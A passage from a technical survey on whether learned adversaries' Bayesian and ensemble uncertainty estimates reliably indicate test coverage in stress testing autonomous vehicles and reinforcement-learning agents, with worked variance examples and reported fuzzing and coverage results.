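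The biggest difference is that an adversary's misplaced confidence is harder to detect. A driving agent that is wrongly confident crashes, and researchers can count the crashes with and without the threshold, but nothing in an adversary's output reveals a failure it missed. The closest substitute for HG-DAgger's human driver would be a set of scenes whose most likely collisions are already known. Testers could record the adversary's confidence both when it finds those collisions and when it doesn't.

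### Beliefs about which adversary is present

Bayesian methods are also used in work on defence against adversaries, where the defender is uncertain rather than the adversary. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) studies a team of cooperating agents in which one member may have failed or come under an attacker's control. The others don't know which member it is or what its objective is. Each agent has a hidden type that represents its objective and stays the same throughout a run. The paper aims for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the others' types, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

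Because the possible adversary types are infinite in number, Kazari and Dán group them by severity, measured by how far each lowers the reward of a fixed reference team. They used four levels and trained an adversary to do as much damage as possible within each. A separate network uses the run so far to estimate which team member is compromised and at what level, and the team's policy takes this belief as an input. In a StarCraft battle with five agents, the team won 72 per cent of games against an attack absent from its training, compared with 33 per cent for a version trained without beliefs.

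This belief is about who the opponent is, and the defender revises it during a run. The uncertainty in Sidrane's proposal is about which of the adversary's own actions is best, and it should shrink over the whole of training. A defender can be certain that it faces a level 4 attacker while that attacker is still far from finding its best attack. Retraining a system under test to hold such beliefs would change what is being tested.

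The adversaries in this study learned by a policy-gradient method and had no measure of their own uncertainty, though one might have helped. Kazari and Dán also tested teams trained by rival methods, each with its own adversary. In the same StarCraft battle, one rival team won 64 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained against, but none against the level 3 adversary, which had trained against a different team. Kazari and Dán attribute such results to adversarial training getting stuck in local optima.

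## How confidence depends on the states sampled in training

Sidrane's proposal is to infer from an adversary's confidence that a region was well sampled. Samples narrow the distribution over a Q-value, but other things narrow it too. The variance formula for a Bayesian last layer is simple enough to work out by hand when this inference holds and when it fails.

### A table of separate states

Start with a network whose last layer has one feature for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Such a network works like a table. Set the prior variance and the noise variance to 1. If the adversary has taken an action $n$ times in a state, the variance of that action's Q-value there is

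$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The variance is 1 before the first visit, 0.1 after 9 visits and 0.01 after 99. An engineer could work out the number of visits from the variance, so the proposal's inference is correct in this case, at least about the number of samples.

The pedestrian's position and speed vary continuously, so the adversary almost never meets exactly the same state twice. If every state had its own feature, almost no variance would fall below 0.5. Useful confidence about a state therefore has to come from samples of other states, and the features determine how much each sample contributes.

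### States that share features

Now give the last layer two features, and let the adversary visit a single state, with features (1, 0), 99 times. The first weight then has a variance of 0.01 and the second still has its prior variance of 1. The formula gives these variances for a few invented states:

| State | Features | Visits | Variance of the Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visited state | (1, 0) | 99 | 0.01 |
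| A similar state | (0.9, 0.436) | 0 | 0.20 |
| An unrelated state | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated state with small features | (0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 |
| A different state that the network maps to the same features | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |

The similar state's variance is $0.9^2 \times 0.01 + 0.436^2 \times 1$, or about 0.20. In the table of separate states, a state would have to be visited four times to reach a variance that low. A million more visits to the first state would only lower the similar state's variance to 0.19, because the remaining variance comes from a feature that the visited state lacks.

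This sharing of information between states is the reason for using a network. Osband and colleagues point out that if values are a weighted sum of $d$ features, an efficient learner needs on the order of $d$ measurements to estimate them everywhere. A learner that counts visits has to cover the whole space to within some radius $\epsilon$, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^d$ measurements. With four features and a radius of 0.1, the efficient learner needs roughly 4 measurements and the one that counts visits needs roughly 10,000.

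The same expression for the width turns up in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed data set. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, prove that the posterior standard deviation of a Q-value is

$$\sqrt{\psi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \psi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \psi(s_i,a_i)\,\psi(s_i,a_i)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $\psi$ is the feature vector of a state and action, the sum runs over the data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. They also show that, with high probability, this width bounds the error that limited data cause in a one-step update. But the proof assumes that the features are known in advance and that rewards and transition probabilities are exactly linear in them. A deep network learns its features from the same runs that the variance is supposed to judge.

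The state with small features has a variance of 0.01, even though the adversary has never visited it or any similar state. Its Q-value is a weighted sum of numbers close to zero, so the prior alone puts the value close to zero with high confidence. In Schwartz's experiments the feature vectors had no fixed length, so the variance is hard to interpret. The thesis therefore also tracked the gap between the Q-values from sampled weights and those from the mean weights, but that gap also depends on the length of the feature vectors.

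A last layer can also have low uncertainty about states far from any sampled in training, once the training data cover every direction in its feature space. Suppose 200,000 transitions have feature vectors of length 1, spread evenly over the 512 directions of a Bayesian deep Q-network's last layer. Each direction then has about 390 transitions' worth of data, and every state in the scene with a feature vector of length 1 has a variance of about 0.0026, whether or not the adversary has been near it.

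### Feature collapse

The other unvisited state with a variance of 0.01 is the most troubling, because its features look normal. The network maps it to (1, 0), so 99 visits elsewhere lower its variance as much as visits to the state itself would. This is feature collapse, the main way a model can become confident about a state it has never sampled.

An adversary can be confident about a kind of state it has never sampled. Suppose one of the network's inputs is 1 if a parked van hides the pedestrian from the car and 0 otherwise, and no run so far has included a van. The weights attached to that input always multiply zero, so the data never change them, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. Eventually the network computes the same features with a van as without one, so the adversary is as confident about a hidden pedestrian as about a visible one.

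A posterior over all the weights would leave the values of states with a van uncertain, because the data contain no information about the van's weights and those weights would keep their prior spread. The Bayesian last layer loses that uncertainty because it treats the earlier weights as known.

A network can also learn to ignore an input that varied in training if that input has made no difference so far. For example, if approaches from the left and right have had the same values in every run, a network that treats them identically fits the data perfectly. This may be correct, because the road could be symmetrical, but the car could also have a fault in its left-hand sensor that appears only at a walking speed the adversary has not yet tried from the left. The variance is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

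A black-box controller may have internal modes that the adversary's inputs omit, so distinct states can be merged before they reach the network. For example, a Q-network that receives only positions and speeds computes the same features for two situations that differ only in the controller's mode. The aircraft studies avoided this by using the full list of past disturbances as the state.

With fixed features, the variance depends only on where the samples lie in feature space. If the network maps two states to the same features, their value estimates can therefore have low variance and still be badly wrong. Suppose two states have true values of −10 and −30, the network maps both to (1, 0), and the adversary visits each 50 times. The posterior for both has a mean of −19.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so each estimate is wrong by about a hundred standard deviations. The standard deviation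 would still be 0.1 if every target had the wrong sign.

An engineer could catch this particular mistake by checking the temporal-difference errors at the two states. They would be around 10, whereas the formula assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a deterministic simulator has no randomness that could explain the difference. This check works only if the adversary has visited both states, because an unvisited state has no errors to inspect.

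### What ensembles do away from the data

How much the members of an ensemble disagree away from the training data depends on how each one extrapolates, which depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the data each member was trained on.

A small regression experiment by Osband and colleagues separates some of these influences. The data are eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with the value 0 at the first ten and 5 at the last. When the members of an ensemble differ only in their starting weights, they fit the points and agree almost completely, even far outside the data. The members of a bootstrapped ensemble disagree widely to the right of the data, because some members' resampled data leave out the single 5. With standard resampling, this happens to about 35 per cent of members. They agree almost completely to the left, where the nearby points in every resample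 are all 0.

An adversary that had found one collision would likewise be uncertain around it and confident about the side of the road where every crossing had been uneventful. Unlike the last-layer variance, the bootstrap's width therefore depends on the targets, but it tends to be small where nothing has happened yet. Adding a prior function fixes the left-hand side of the example.

The result in the SUNRISE paper is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues drew twenty points from the curve $y = x^3$, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and trained ten networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They describe the resulting variance on unseen inputs as well calibrated. Their evidence is a plot, and they don't count how often the true curve lies inside the stated range.

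The toy ensemble also differs from the agent it is meant to support. Each of its networks had a 30 per cent chance of being trained on each point, so a typical network trained on six of the twenty points. Much of the disagreement between networks must come from these differences in training data. SUNRISE agents usually performed best when all five networks trained on all the data, which removes this source of disagreement.

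Gaps between the samples make the test harder, and a search that keeps returning to a few promising situations would leave such gaps. Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew a random smooth curve over an interval of length 10 and placed the training points in three tight clusters of 50 points each. A bootstrapped ensemble became confident in the gaps, although its predictions there were inaccurate. An ensemble with the usual prior functions, which are randomly initialised networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), was also confident and inaccurate there.

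The prior functions failed because the random ReLU networks were almost straight lines over this interval, so cancelling them at the clusters also cancelled most of them in between. The same effect occurs when the model is exactly a straight line. With 50 points at $x = 0$, 50 at $x = 10$, a noise variance of 1 and a very wide prior, the variance of the fitted line is 0.02 at each cluster, 0.10 at $x = 20$ and only 0.01 at $x = 5$. The model is most confident halfway between the clusters, where it has no data, because any line that passes close to both clusters must pass close to the same point between them.

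Suppose an adversary uses an ensemble to estimate confidence, and its training samples only pedestrians who start one metre or five metres from the lane. The ensemble could still indicate high confidence for pedestrians who start three metres away, even though training included none.

Ensemble members can become too similar, so another option is to train them to disagree. Yu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement about actions missing from the data. With this term, their method needs two to five networks, where earlier methods used ten to fifty. But the designer sets the term's weight, so the spread of the members' predictions away from the data is partly a design choice.

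The term would also work badly in stress testing. It pairs recorded states with actions from the current policy, which are often untried in a fixed data set. But an adversary that is still running simulations takes its current policy's actions more than any others, so the term would keep the adversary's confidence low for the actions it had tested most.

### Choosing a length scale

Diaz-Bone and colleagues' remedy is a prior function built from random cosine waves, which they call a randomised Fourier network. It approximates a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that specifies directly how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. In their version the correlation is

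$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how fast the correlation falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$.

The choice of $\ell$ can matter more than the samples do. Suppose the adversary knows the exact value of an action at two positions of the pedestrian, two metres apart. For a Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1, the variance halfway between them is:

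| Length scale | Variance at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 |
| 1 m | 0.35 |
| 4 m | 0.002 |

An engineer could call the midpoint completely untested or thoroughly tested on the strength of the same two samples.

In the experiment with three clusters, uncertainty under the Fourier prior remained in the gaps and grew with distance from the data. The test suited this prior because the curve came from a Gaussian process with the same kind of correlation. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also used eight standard regression data sets, sorting the points in each by one input and withholding the middle third from training. The ranking score below is the probability that a badly predicted point outside the training range gets a higher stated uncertainty than a point inside it, so 0.5 is chance. The correlation is between stated uncertainty and actual error.

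| Ensemble | Ranking score, eight data sets | Correlation, eight data sets | Ranking score, random curve | Correlation, random curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Fourier prior, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Fourier prior, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

The Fourier prior is best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but on the real data sets the plain bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty correlates more closely with error size, although none of the correlations on those data sets is strong.

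The ReLU prior scored 0.995 on the random curve even though its uncertainty was far too small in the gaps. The score depends only on how the uncertainties rank, and uncertainty was still slightly larger in the gaps than at the clusters. Such a prior could work well for an agent that explores wherever its uncertainty is highest, but not for an engineer who stops testing once the uncertainty falls below a threshold.

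These are regression results, and in Q-learning the link between width and samples can be even weaker. On a cart-pole task with a fixed policy, ordinary temporal-difference training with a Fourier prior gave nearly the same uncertainty in states the policy visited often and those it rarely reached. The difference reappeared when the researchers trained the reward and the prior separately, as DEVOTE does.

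Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each task by trying 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 and keeping the value that gave the best exploration. The best value was 1 for a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 for the Cheetah robot, which has 17 state variables. They suggest that a smoother prior works better in many dimensions because a fast-varying one is hard to cancel there, even at visited states. If so, the best length scale for exploration depends on what the network can learn as well as on how quickly the true values change.

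With only 1,024 waves, the model also tends to underestimate uncertainty away from the data. This effect, called variance starvation, occurs in models with a fixed number of random features, and the last layer's 512 directions cause the same kind of problem.

### When the system under test changes abruptly

Choosing a length scale $\ell$ means assuming that, for the system under test, the adversary's prospects hardly change when the pedestrian's situation changes by much less than $\ell$. This correlation function also rules out jumps in those prospects, whatever the value of $\ell$.

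A controller's behaviour can change abruptly between nearby states. For example, the driving model in the crosswalk study ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so its braking changes at the kerb. If the adversary has an exact value for a pedestrian five centimetres behind the kerb, and the length scale is one metre, the variance for a pedestrian five centimetres past it is 0.01. That is the same variance as after 99 visits in the table of separate states, even though no run has tested how the car responds to someone in the road.

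The reward also introduces a discontinuity. In that study, a run without a collision receives a penalty of at least 10,000 and a collision adds no penalty, so two almost identical walks can differ by 10,000 in value if one hits the bumper and the other just misses it. The adversary is searching for this boundary, where a smooth prior makes the network most overconfident.

A shorter length scale would keep the far side of the edge uncertain, but it would also apply to the large areas where nothing changes abruptly. With four inputs, making the length scale a hundred times shorter in each would require roughly a hundred million times as many samples to bring the variance down everywhere. An engineer who knew where the controller switches could give the network that information as an extra input, but a black-box test does not reveal it.

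Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that their simple smoothness assumptions may become limiting in higher dimensions or with learned representations. They constructed their regression curve to be smooth, so it provides no evidence about controllers that switch.

### When nearby states are unrelated

The Deep Sea grid is an extreme case of abrupt change between states. Each square has its own code, and the experimenters scramble which action means "right" on each square, so knowing the best action on one square doesn't help on its neighbour.

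This is why van der Vaart suspects that SMC-DQN lost its advantage over prior functions there because of generalisation, though the dissertation does not test this separately. In SMC-DQN's network, each square has its own 50 first-layer weights, which the data change only if the agent visits that square. All 900 squares share the later layers, so what the agent learns on visited squares also changes the values of the others.

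The agent's confidence estimates remained useful despite the sharing. Maps of one 30 × 30 grid at four points during training show the spread of the Q-values next to the number of visits. The spread stays high on squares the agent has not reached. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per move, so it can never reach 435 of the 900 squares, and more training would not make it confident across the whole grid.

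In the DEVOTE experiments on a 50 × 50 Deep Sea grid, the length scale made almost no difference to how much of the grid the agent explored. The codes of any two squares are equally far apart, so a Gaussian process gives every pair the same correlation, 0.37 for a length scale of 1 and 0.98 for 7.5. After visits to many squares, the variance on an unvisited one would settle at about 0.63 for a length scale of 1 and 0.02 for 7.5. In both cases unvisited squares have higher variance than visited ones, which is enough to guide exploration. But if an engineer used a length scale of 7.5 and counted squares with variance below 0.05 as tested, the whole grid would pass, including squares that no run had entered.

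### How old samples lose their credit

Confidence can also drain away from states that the adversary did test. In the Bayesian last layer, the forgetting factor $\alpha$ multiplies the weight of old samples by $1-\alpha$ at every posterior update. Suppose the adversary visited a state 99 times early on, and those transitions have since dropped out of the replay buffer. In the table of separate states, the variance after $k$ further updates is

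$$\frac{1}{1 + 99\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

| Updates since the last sample | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The mean also moves back towards its prior value of zero. If all 99 targets were −20, then with $\alpha = 0.01$ the estimate rises to −7.9 after 500 updates. The adversary then overestimates the state's value, so it will probably return to the state. For testing, this is safer than underestimating the value, because it leads to repeated work rather than skipped work.

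The running sum doesn't count transitions that are still in the buffer exactly either. Each update draws a random batch, so the sum depends on a state's share of the buffer. If the 99 transitions are among 100,000 and the batch size is 2,000, about two of them enter each update. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the sum levels off at the equivalent of 198 visits, twice the real number, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ at about 2. If the adversary then collects 900,000 transitions elsewhere, these figures fall to about 20 and 0.2, even though all 99 transitions are still in the buffer. An engineer who wants to know how often the adversary has tried something would do better to keep a separate log.

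No formula determines how an ensemble's confidence changes once the buffer has dropped a region's transitions. Training no longer corrects the members' value estimates there, while their shared weights keep changing to fit newer data. The estimates may diverge, which lowers confidence as it should. But because the members train on the same new data, their estimates may instead shift in the same direction, and the ensemble then stays confident in a value that has become wrong.

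SUNRISE used a buffer of 100,000 transitions in its experiments with camera images. The deep learner in the first crosswalk scene took 800,000 steps, so a buffer of that size would hold only the last eighth of its experience, collected mostly after the policy had converged on one type of collision.

SMC-DQN avoids such losses because it keeps every transition. A transition deleted from its buffer would stop influencing the posterior the next time the target networks changed. Keeping them all takes little memory in a test like the crosswalk, where each transition consists of about fifteen numbers and 800,000 transitions fit in 50 megabytes.

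## Where an adversary collects its samples, and how test coverage is measured

An adversary in adaptive stress testing earns the most reward by causing a likely failure, so once it finds one, it tends to keep causing it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes the method's "tendency to repeatedly converge on single failures". Most samples then lie along one route through the state space. The samples from elsewhere were mostly collected before the adversary settled on that failure, and a few come from random variation in its actions.

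Suppose the pedestrian makes 10,000 crossings from the same kerb and learns early on that holding course leads to a collision. It might hold course 9,400 times, slow down halfway 500 times, stop in the car's lane 99 times and turn back once. If each of these choices has its own Q-value, with prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior variances are about 0.0001, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.5. On a map of the crossing, confidence would be very high in a narrow band from the kerb to the point of impact and low almost everywhere else.

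This map would be correct, and an engineer could use it to see that turning back still needs testing. If the Q-network shares features between states, samples in the band also lower the variance outside it, so the more uneven the sampling, the more of the map depends on generalisation.

### Choosing uncertain actions

SUNRISE and similar methods work against the imbalance by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated value. But the bonus only brings the adversary back to an action while it could still make up for a lower estimate. Say that the adversary knows holding course is worth −2, and that the bonus equals one standard deviation. For any other action, the estimate starts at the prior mean of 0 and the standard deviation at 10, falling to $10/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ tries. In this invented case, the adversary gives up on other actions quickly:

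| True value of the other action | Tries before the adversary gives up | Standard deviation at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14 | 2.6 |
| −12 | 2 | 5.8 |
| −30 | 1 | 7.1 |

The uncertainty left at the end mostly reflects how unattractive each action looked, because the adversary samples unattractive actions less. This is efficient for finding the single most likely failure, since a more precise value for a clearly worse action would not change which action is best. But it leaves much of the scene poorly covered, and an engineer also wants to know about less likely failures. The crosswalk reward worsens coverage further because a run without a collision receives a penalty of at least 10,000. A region whose first few runs end without a collision therefore looks far worse than one with a known collision, and only a bonus in the thousands would bring the adversary back.

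*Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) uses two simpler safeguards. Each training run starts in a random state, with some chance of every state, and the probability of any action never falls below a fixed $\epsilon$. In a finite world, such an adversary will eventually try everything, but this can take a very long time. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and a failure requires five particular actions that the adversary currently avoids, it will try that sequence about once in ten billion attempts. Random starts help more, since some runs begin with the pedestrian already in the middle of the road, but the adversary still heads from there towards the failure it has already found.

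Other guided searches also give a lopsided picture of where an agent fails. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained agent on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, by varying only the initial horizontal and vertical push. An evolutionary search and a fuzzing search (which repeatedly alters promising test inputs) found specific clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when pushed downwards to the right. Random testing could spread over the whole range because only two numbers varied, but it can't do so in a scene with dozens.

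### Rewarding breadth directly

As a remedy, the 2019 study of reward augmentation also added a reward for trajectories that differ from one another, and adaptive stress testing then found a much more varied set of failures. A separate version rewarded improper responses by the car and found more cases where the car was at fault. The study left combining the two rewards to future work.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes an evolutionary search for test scenarios that optimises for variety as well as the likelihood of failure. The search found up to 83 per cent more unique failures in a self-driving car, and up to 40 per cent more in a parking agent, than a search for failures alone. This suggests that a search can cover more varied scenarios without finding fewer failures, at least when the count excludes duplicates.

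The most detailed earlier work on learned adversaries is the intrinsically motivated adversarial policy, or IMAP. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to disrupt simulated robots, either by adding small errors to the robot's observations or by playing against it, and added one of four bonus terms to the adversary's objective. Below, $d(s)$ is the share of time that the adversary's current policy spends in state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ is the sum of these shares over all its past policies.

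| Bonus | Formula | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | $-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$ | Spreading current visits evenly |
| Policy coverage | $-\sum_s \rho(s)\ln \rho(s)$ | Going where earlier policies rarely went |
| Risk | $-\sum_s d(s)\,\lVert s - s^*\rVert$ | Keeping the system under test near a chosen weak state $s^*$ |
| Divergence | $\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_m)$ | Acting unlike $\pi_m$, a network that imitates the past policies |

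The state-coverage formula is the entropy of the visits. If the pedestrian spends 97 per cent of its time in one of four regions and 1 per cent in each of the other three, the entropy is 0.17. If it spends equal time in each, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four regions. Zheng and colleagues suggest using the robot's starting state as $s^*$ in the risk bonus, so the adversary earns that bonus by holding the robot back. In the divergence bonus, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

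In a continuous space, the program uses the distance from a state to its $K$-th nearest neighbour among the stored states to estimate how densely the adversary has sampled the area around that state. A larger distance means a lower density. A mechanism called bias reduction adjusts the weight of the exploration bonus during training. The weight starts at 1 and falls when the attack gets weaker from one update to the next, so that exploration doesn't keep the adversary from causing failures.

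The baseline explored only by adding random noise to its actions. In nine tasks where the robot earned its reward only by completing the task, the robot's average score was 0.97 without an attack and 0.40 under the baseline attack. Under attacks with a bonus, the score was 0.34 for state coverage, 0.28 for policy coverage, 0.56 for risk and 0.40 for divergence. Bias reduction, with the best bonus chosen for each task, lowered it to 0.21. In YouShallNotPass, a game in which the adversary blocks a runner, policy coverage with bias reduction raised the adversary's success rate from 59.64 to 83.91 per cent. The policy coverage bonus has one part for the adversary's own states and one for the runner's. Without the runner's part, the success rate fell back to about 60 per cent, so the improvement came from pushing the runner, the system under test, into unfamiliar states.

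One of the nine tasks shows that narrow exploration can make a vulnerable policy look robust. A walking robot scored 0.95 without an attack and 0.85 under the baseline, but the adversary with the risk bonus lowered its score to −0.04 using a tenth of the training budget. The same bonus had no effect on a humanoid robot learning to stand, which scored 0.99, while the baseline lowered its score to 0.88. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise trying all four bonuses, one at a time. These scores measure the strength of an attack, not how much of the state space the adversary visited.

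### Curiosity as a novelty signal

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) estimates novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's output on the states the test has visited. The corrector in DEVOTE cancels a random prior function in much the same way. A state's novelty is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is small for states the tester has visited often. A scenario's novelty is the average over all states in its run. He and colleagues interpret the squared difference as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

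CureFuzz is a fuzzer, not a learned adversary. It alters only the starting situation, so nothing acts against the system under test during the run. It keeps a pool of starting situations and gives priority to altering those that are novel, those where the system earned little reward, and those where a tiny change at the start led to a very different end.

He et al. compared CureFuzz with two other tools. MDPFuzz uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions to estimate how densely a test has sampled its states, and G-Model generates scenarios with a diffusion model. The table gives the average number of crashes over five 12-hour fuzzing runs. The last column shows CureFuzz without its novelty signal.

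| System under test | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz, no novelty signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| Car trained by imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Three cooperating agents | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| Walking robot | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

G-Model found more crashes than CureFuzz with the cooperating agents because it concentrated on starting positions near the edge of the permitted area, where crashes were common. CureFuzz's crashes were spread more widely. Many failures can therefore come from a small part of the scene.

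### Comparisons from 2026

CureFuzz's results were much less favourable in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a benchmark from July 2026. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the task from the same start, which rules out impossible situations. CureFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing on every task. On the walking robot it found 1,000, against 8,026 for random testing and 11,945 for an updated MDPFuzz. It found exactly 1,000 in every repeat, the same as the number of starting situations it received. Kang and colleagues attribute this to CureFuzz discarding starting situations too early.

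Breadth looks different again. The benchmark grouped the crashes into clusters, once by starting situation and once by what happened during the run. These are the results for the driving simulator CARLA, averaged over five repeats:

| Method | Crashes | Clusters of starting situations | Clusters of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
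| G-Model | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz (cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones) | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz (searches for failures that differ in behaviour) | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour. G-Model found many kinds of behaviour from very similar starting conditions, so variety in the inputs only weakly predicts variety in the car's behaviour. The numbers are noisy, and for four of the six methods the crash count had a relative standard deviation above 40 per cent.

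SeqDivFuzz, which searches for new states, found the fewest crashes on two of the three tasks, but its crashes were the most useful for repair. When Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on each method's crashes in turn, only SeqDivFuzz's crashes made the robot more robust against all six methods.

The methods also had almost no crash-inducing starting situations in common, so there are probably many that none of them found. If the methods had mostly found the same ones, an engineer might suspect that few remained. A region where one method found nothing may well contain failures that another would find.

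*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Sidrane's setting, because its adversary is a learning agent that drives a car. The paper compares this adversary with cross-entropy search, which samples attacks from a distribution and shifts it towards the ones that worked. The learned adversary found fewer failures than the search in a single-lane platoon (104 against 528) but more on a multi-lane highway (155 against 118).

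Chang and colleagues also measured how well the failures covered a set of features such as time until collision. They used discrepancy, which measures how far the points are from evenly spread, and dispersion, which measures the largest gap. Lower is better for both. In the platoon, the learned adversary did slightly better than sampling on discrepancy (0.094 against 0.111) and dispersion (0.903 against 0.954). On the highway, its discrepancy was clearly worse (0.147 against 0.092) and its dispersion slightly better. So learning an adversary doesn't by itself make a test narrower or broader than sampling does.

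### Checking confidence against a log of visits

To check whether low posterior uncertainty marks a densely sampled region, an engineer needs a measure of sampling density that doesn't come from the Q-network. The engineer logs every state the adversary visits, divides the scene into regions, counts the samples in each, and compares the counts with the width of the posterior there. The engineer looks for regions with a narrow posterior and few samples, because their confidence must come from generalisation or from the prior. The available measures differ mainly in how they define a region.

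The simplest is a grid. If the pedestrian's relative position and velocity take four numbers, ten segments for each number give 10,000 cells, and the share of cells with at least one visit is a measure of state coverage. With a hundred segments each, there are 100 million cells, and the 800,000 steps in the first crosswalk scene of Koren and colleagues could fill at most 0.8 per cent of them. He and colleagues report how quickly CureFuzz's own share collapsed as the grid became finer:

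| System under test | 5 segments | 10 segments | 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 8.0% | 3.4% | 0.01% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 11% | 1.2% | 0.0006% |
| Three cooperating agents | 0.059% | 0.00007% | about $10^{-16}$% |

On the finest grids nearly every cell is empty, so the check would flag almost any confident prediction. On the coarsest grids one cell may contain both sides of the kerb, and samples from the pavement would count as tests of the road. The engineer has to choose a cell size, much as a smooth prior requires a choice of length scale. Many cells may also be impossible to reach, so even a perfect test might not bring the share close to 100 per cent. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses an "approximate pseudo-coverage", a score where higher is better but which isn't presented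 as the true share.

The nearest-neighbour distance from IMAP does not need the grid. The engineer can calculate it for any state and check whether the posterior widens as the distance grows. However, distances also become less informative in high dimensions. If $N$ samples are spread evenly through a space with $d$ dimensions, a cube that contains one sample on average has sides $N^{-1/d}$ times the full range. For a million samples, that is 3 per cent of the range in 4 dimensions, 44 per cent in 17 (the Cheetah robot) and 88 per cent in 111 (the four-legged Ant robot). Real runs stay within a small part of such a space, so visited states are closer together than this, but an untried state may be about equally far from all of them.

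### Counting combinations of conditions

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces the number of regions to cover by considering combinations of only $k$ conditions at a time. Experts first list the conditions, such as weather or a partly hidden pedestrian, each with a few possible values. A test set has full $k$-projection coverage if, for every choice of $k$ conditions, it includes every combination of their values often enough.

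A small example shows the effect of $k$. Suppose the conditions are starting distance, walking speed and sensor error, and each can be low, medium or high. Of six runs, three are (high, low, high), two are (medium, medium, medium) and one is (low, high, low), so the six runs cover only three combinations.

- For $k=1$, every value of every condition occurs, so coverage is 9 out of 9, or 100 per cent.
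- For $k=2$, there are three pairs of conditions with nine combinations each, and the runs include three of each nine. Coverage is 9 out of 27, or 33 per cent.
- For $k=3$, there are 27 combinations and the runs include three, or 11 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues also let experts ask for more than one run per combination. If each value needs two runs and each pair of values needs four, the same six runs score 15 out of 18 for $k=1$ and 18 out of 108 for $k=2$.

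With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, multiplying by 9 instead of 27.) Each run covers 190 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 1,710.

In a scene with many conditions, an engineer can use this coverage measure to check the adversary's confidence. For each pair of values that never occurred together in the log, they can create a few states with that pair and look at the posterior. If the log contains hidden pedestrians and rain, but never both together, the adversary's confidence about a hidden pedestrian in the rain should be lower. A network that adds up the effects of the two conditions may be confident anyway. The check misses failures that need more than $k$ conditions at once, and failures that depend on a condition the experts left off the list.

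### Flattening the scene into two dimensions

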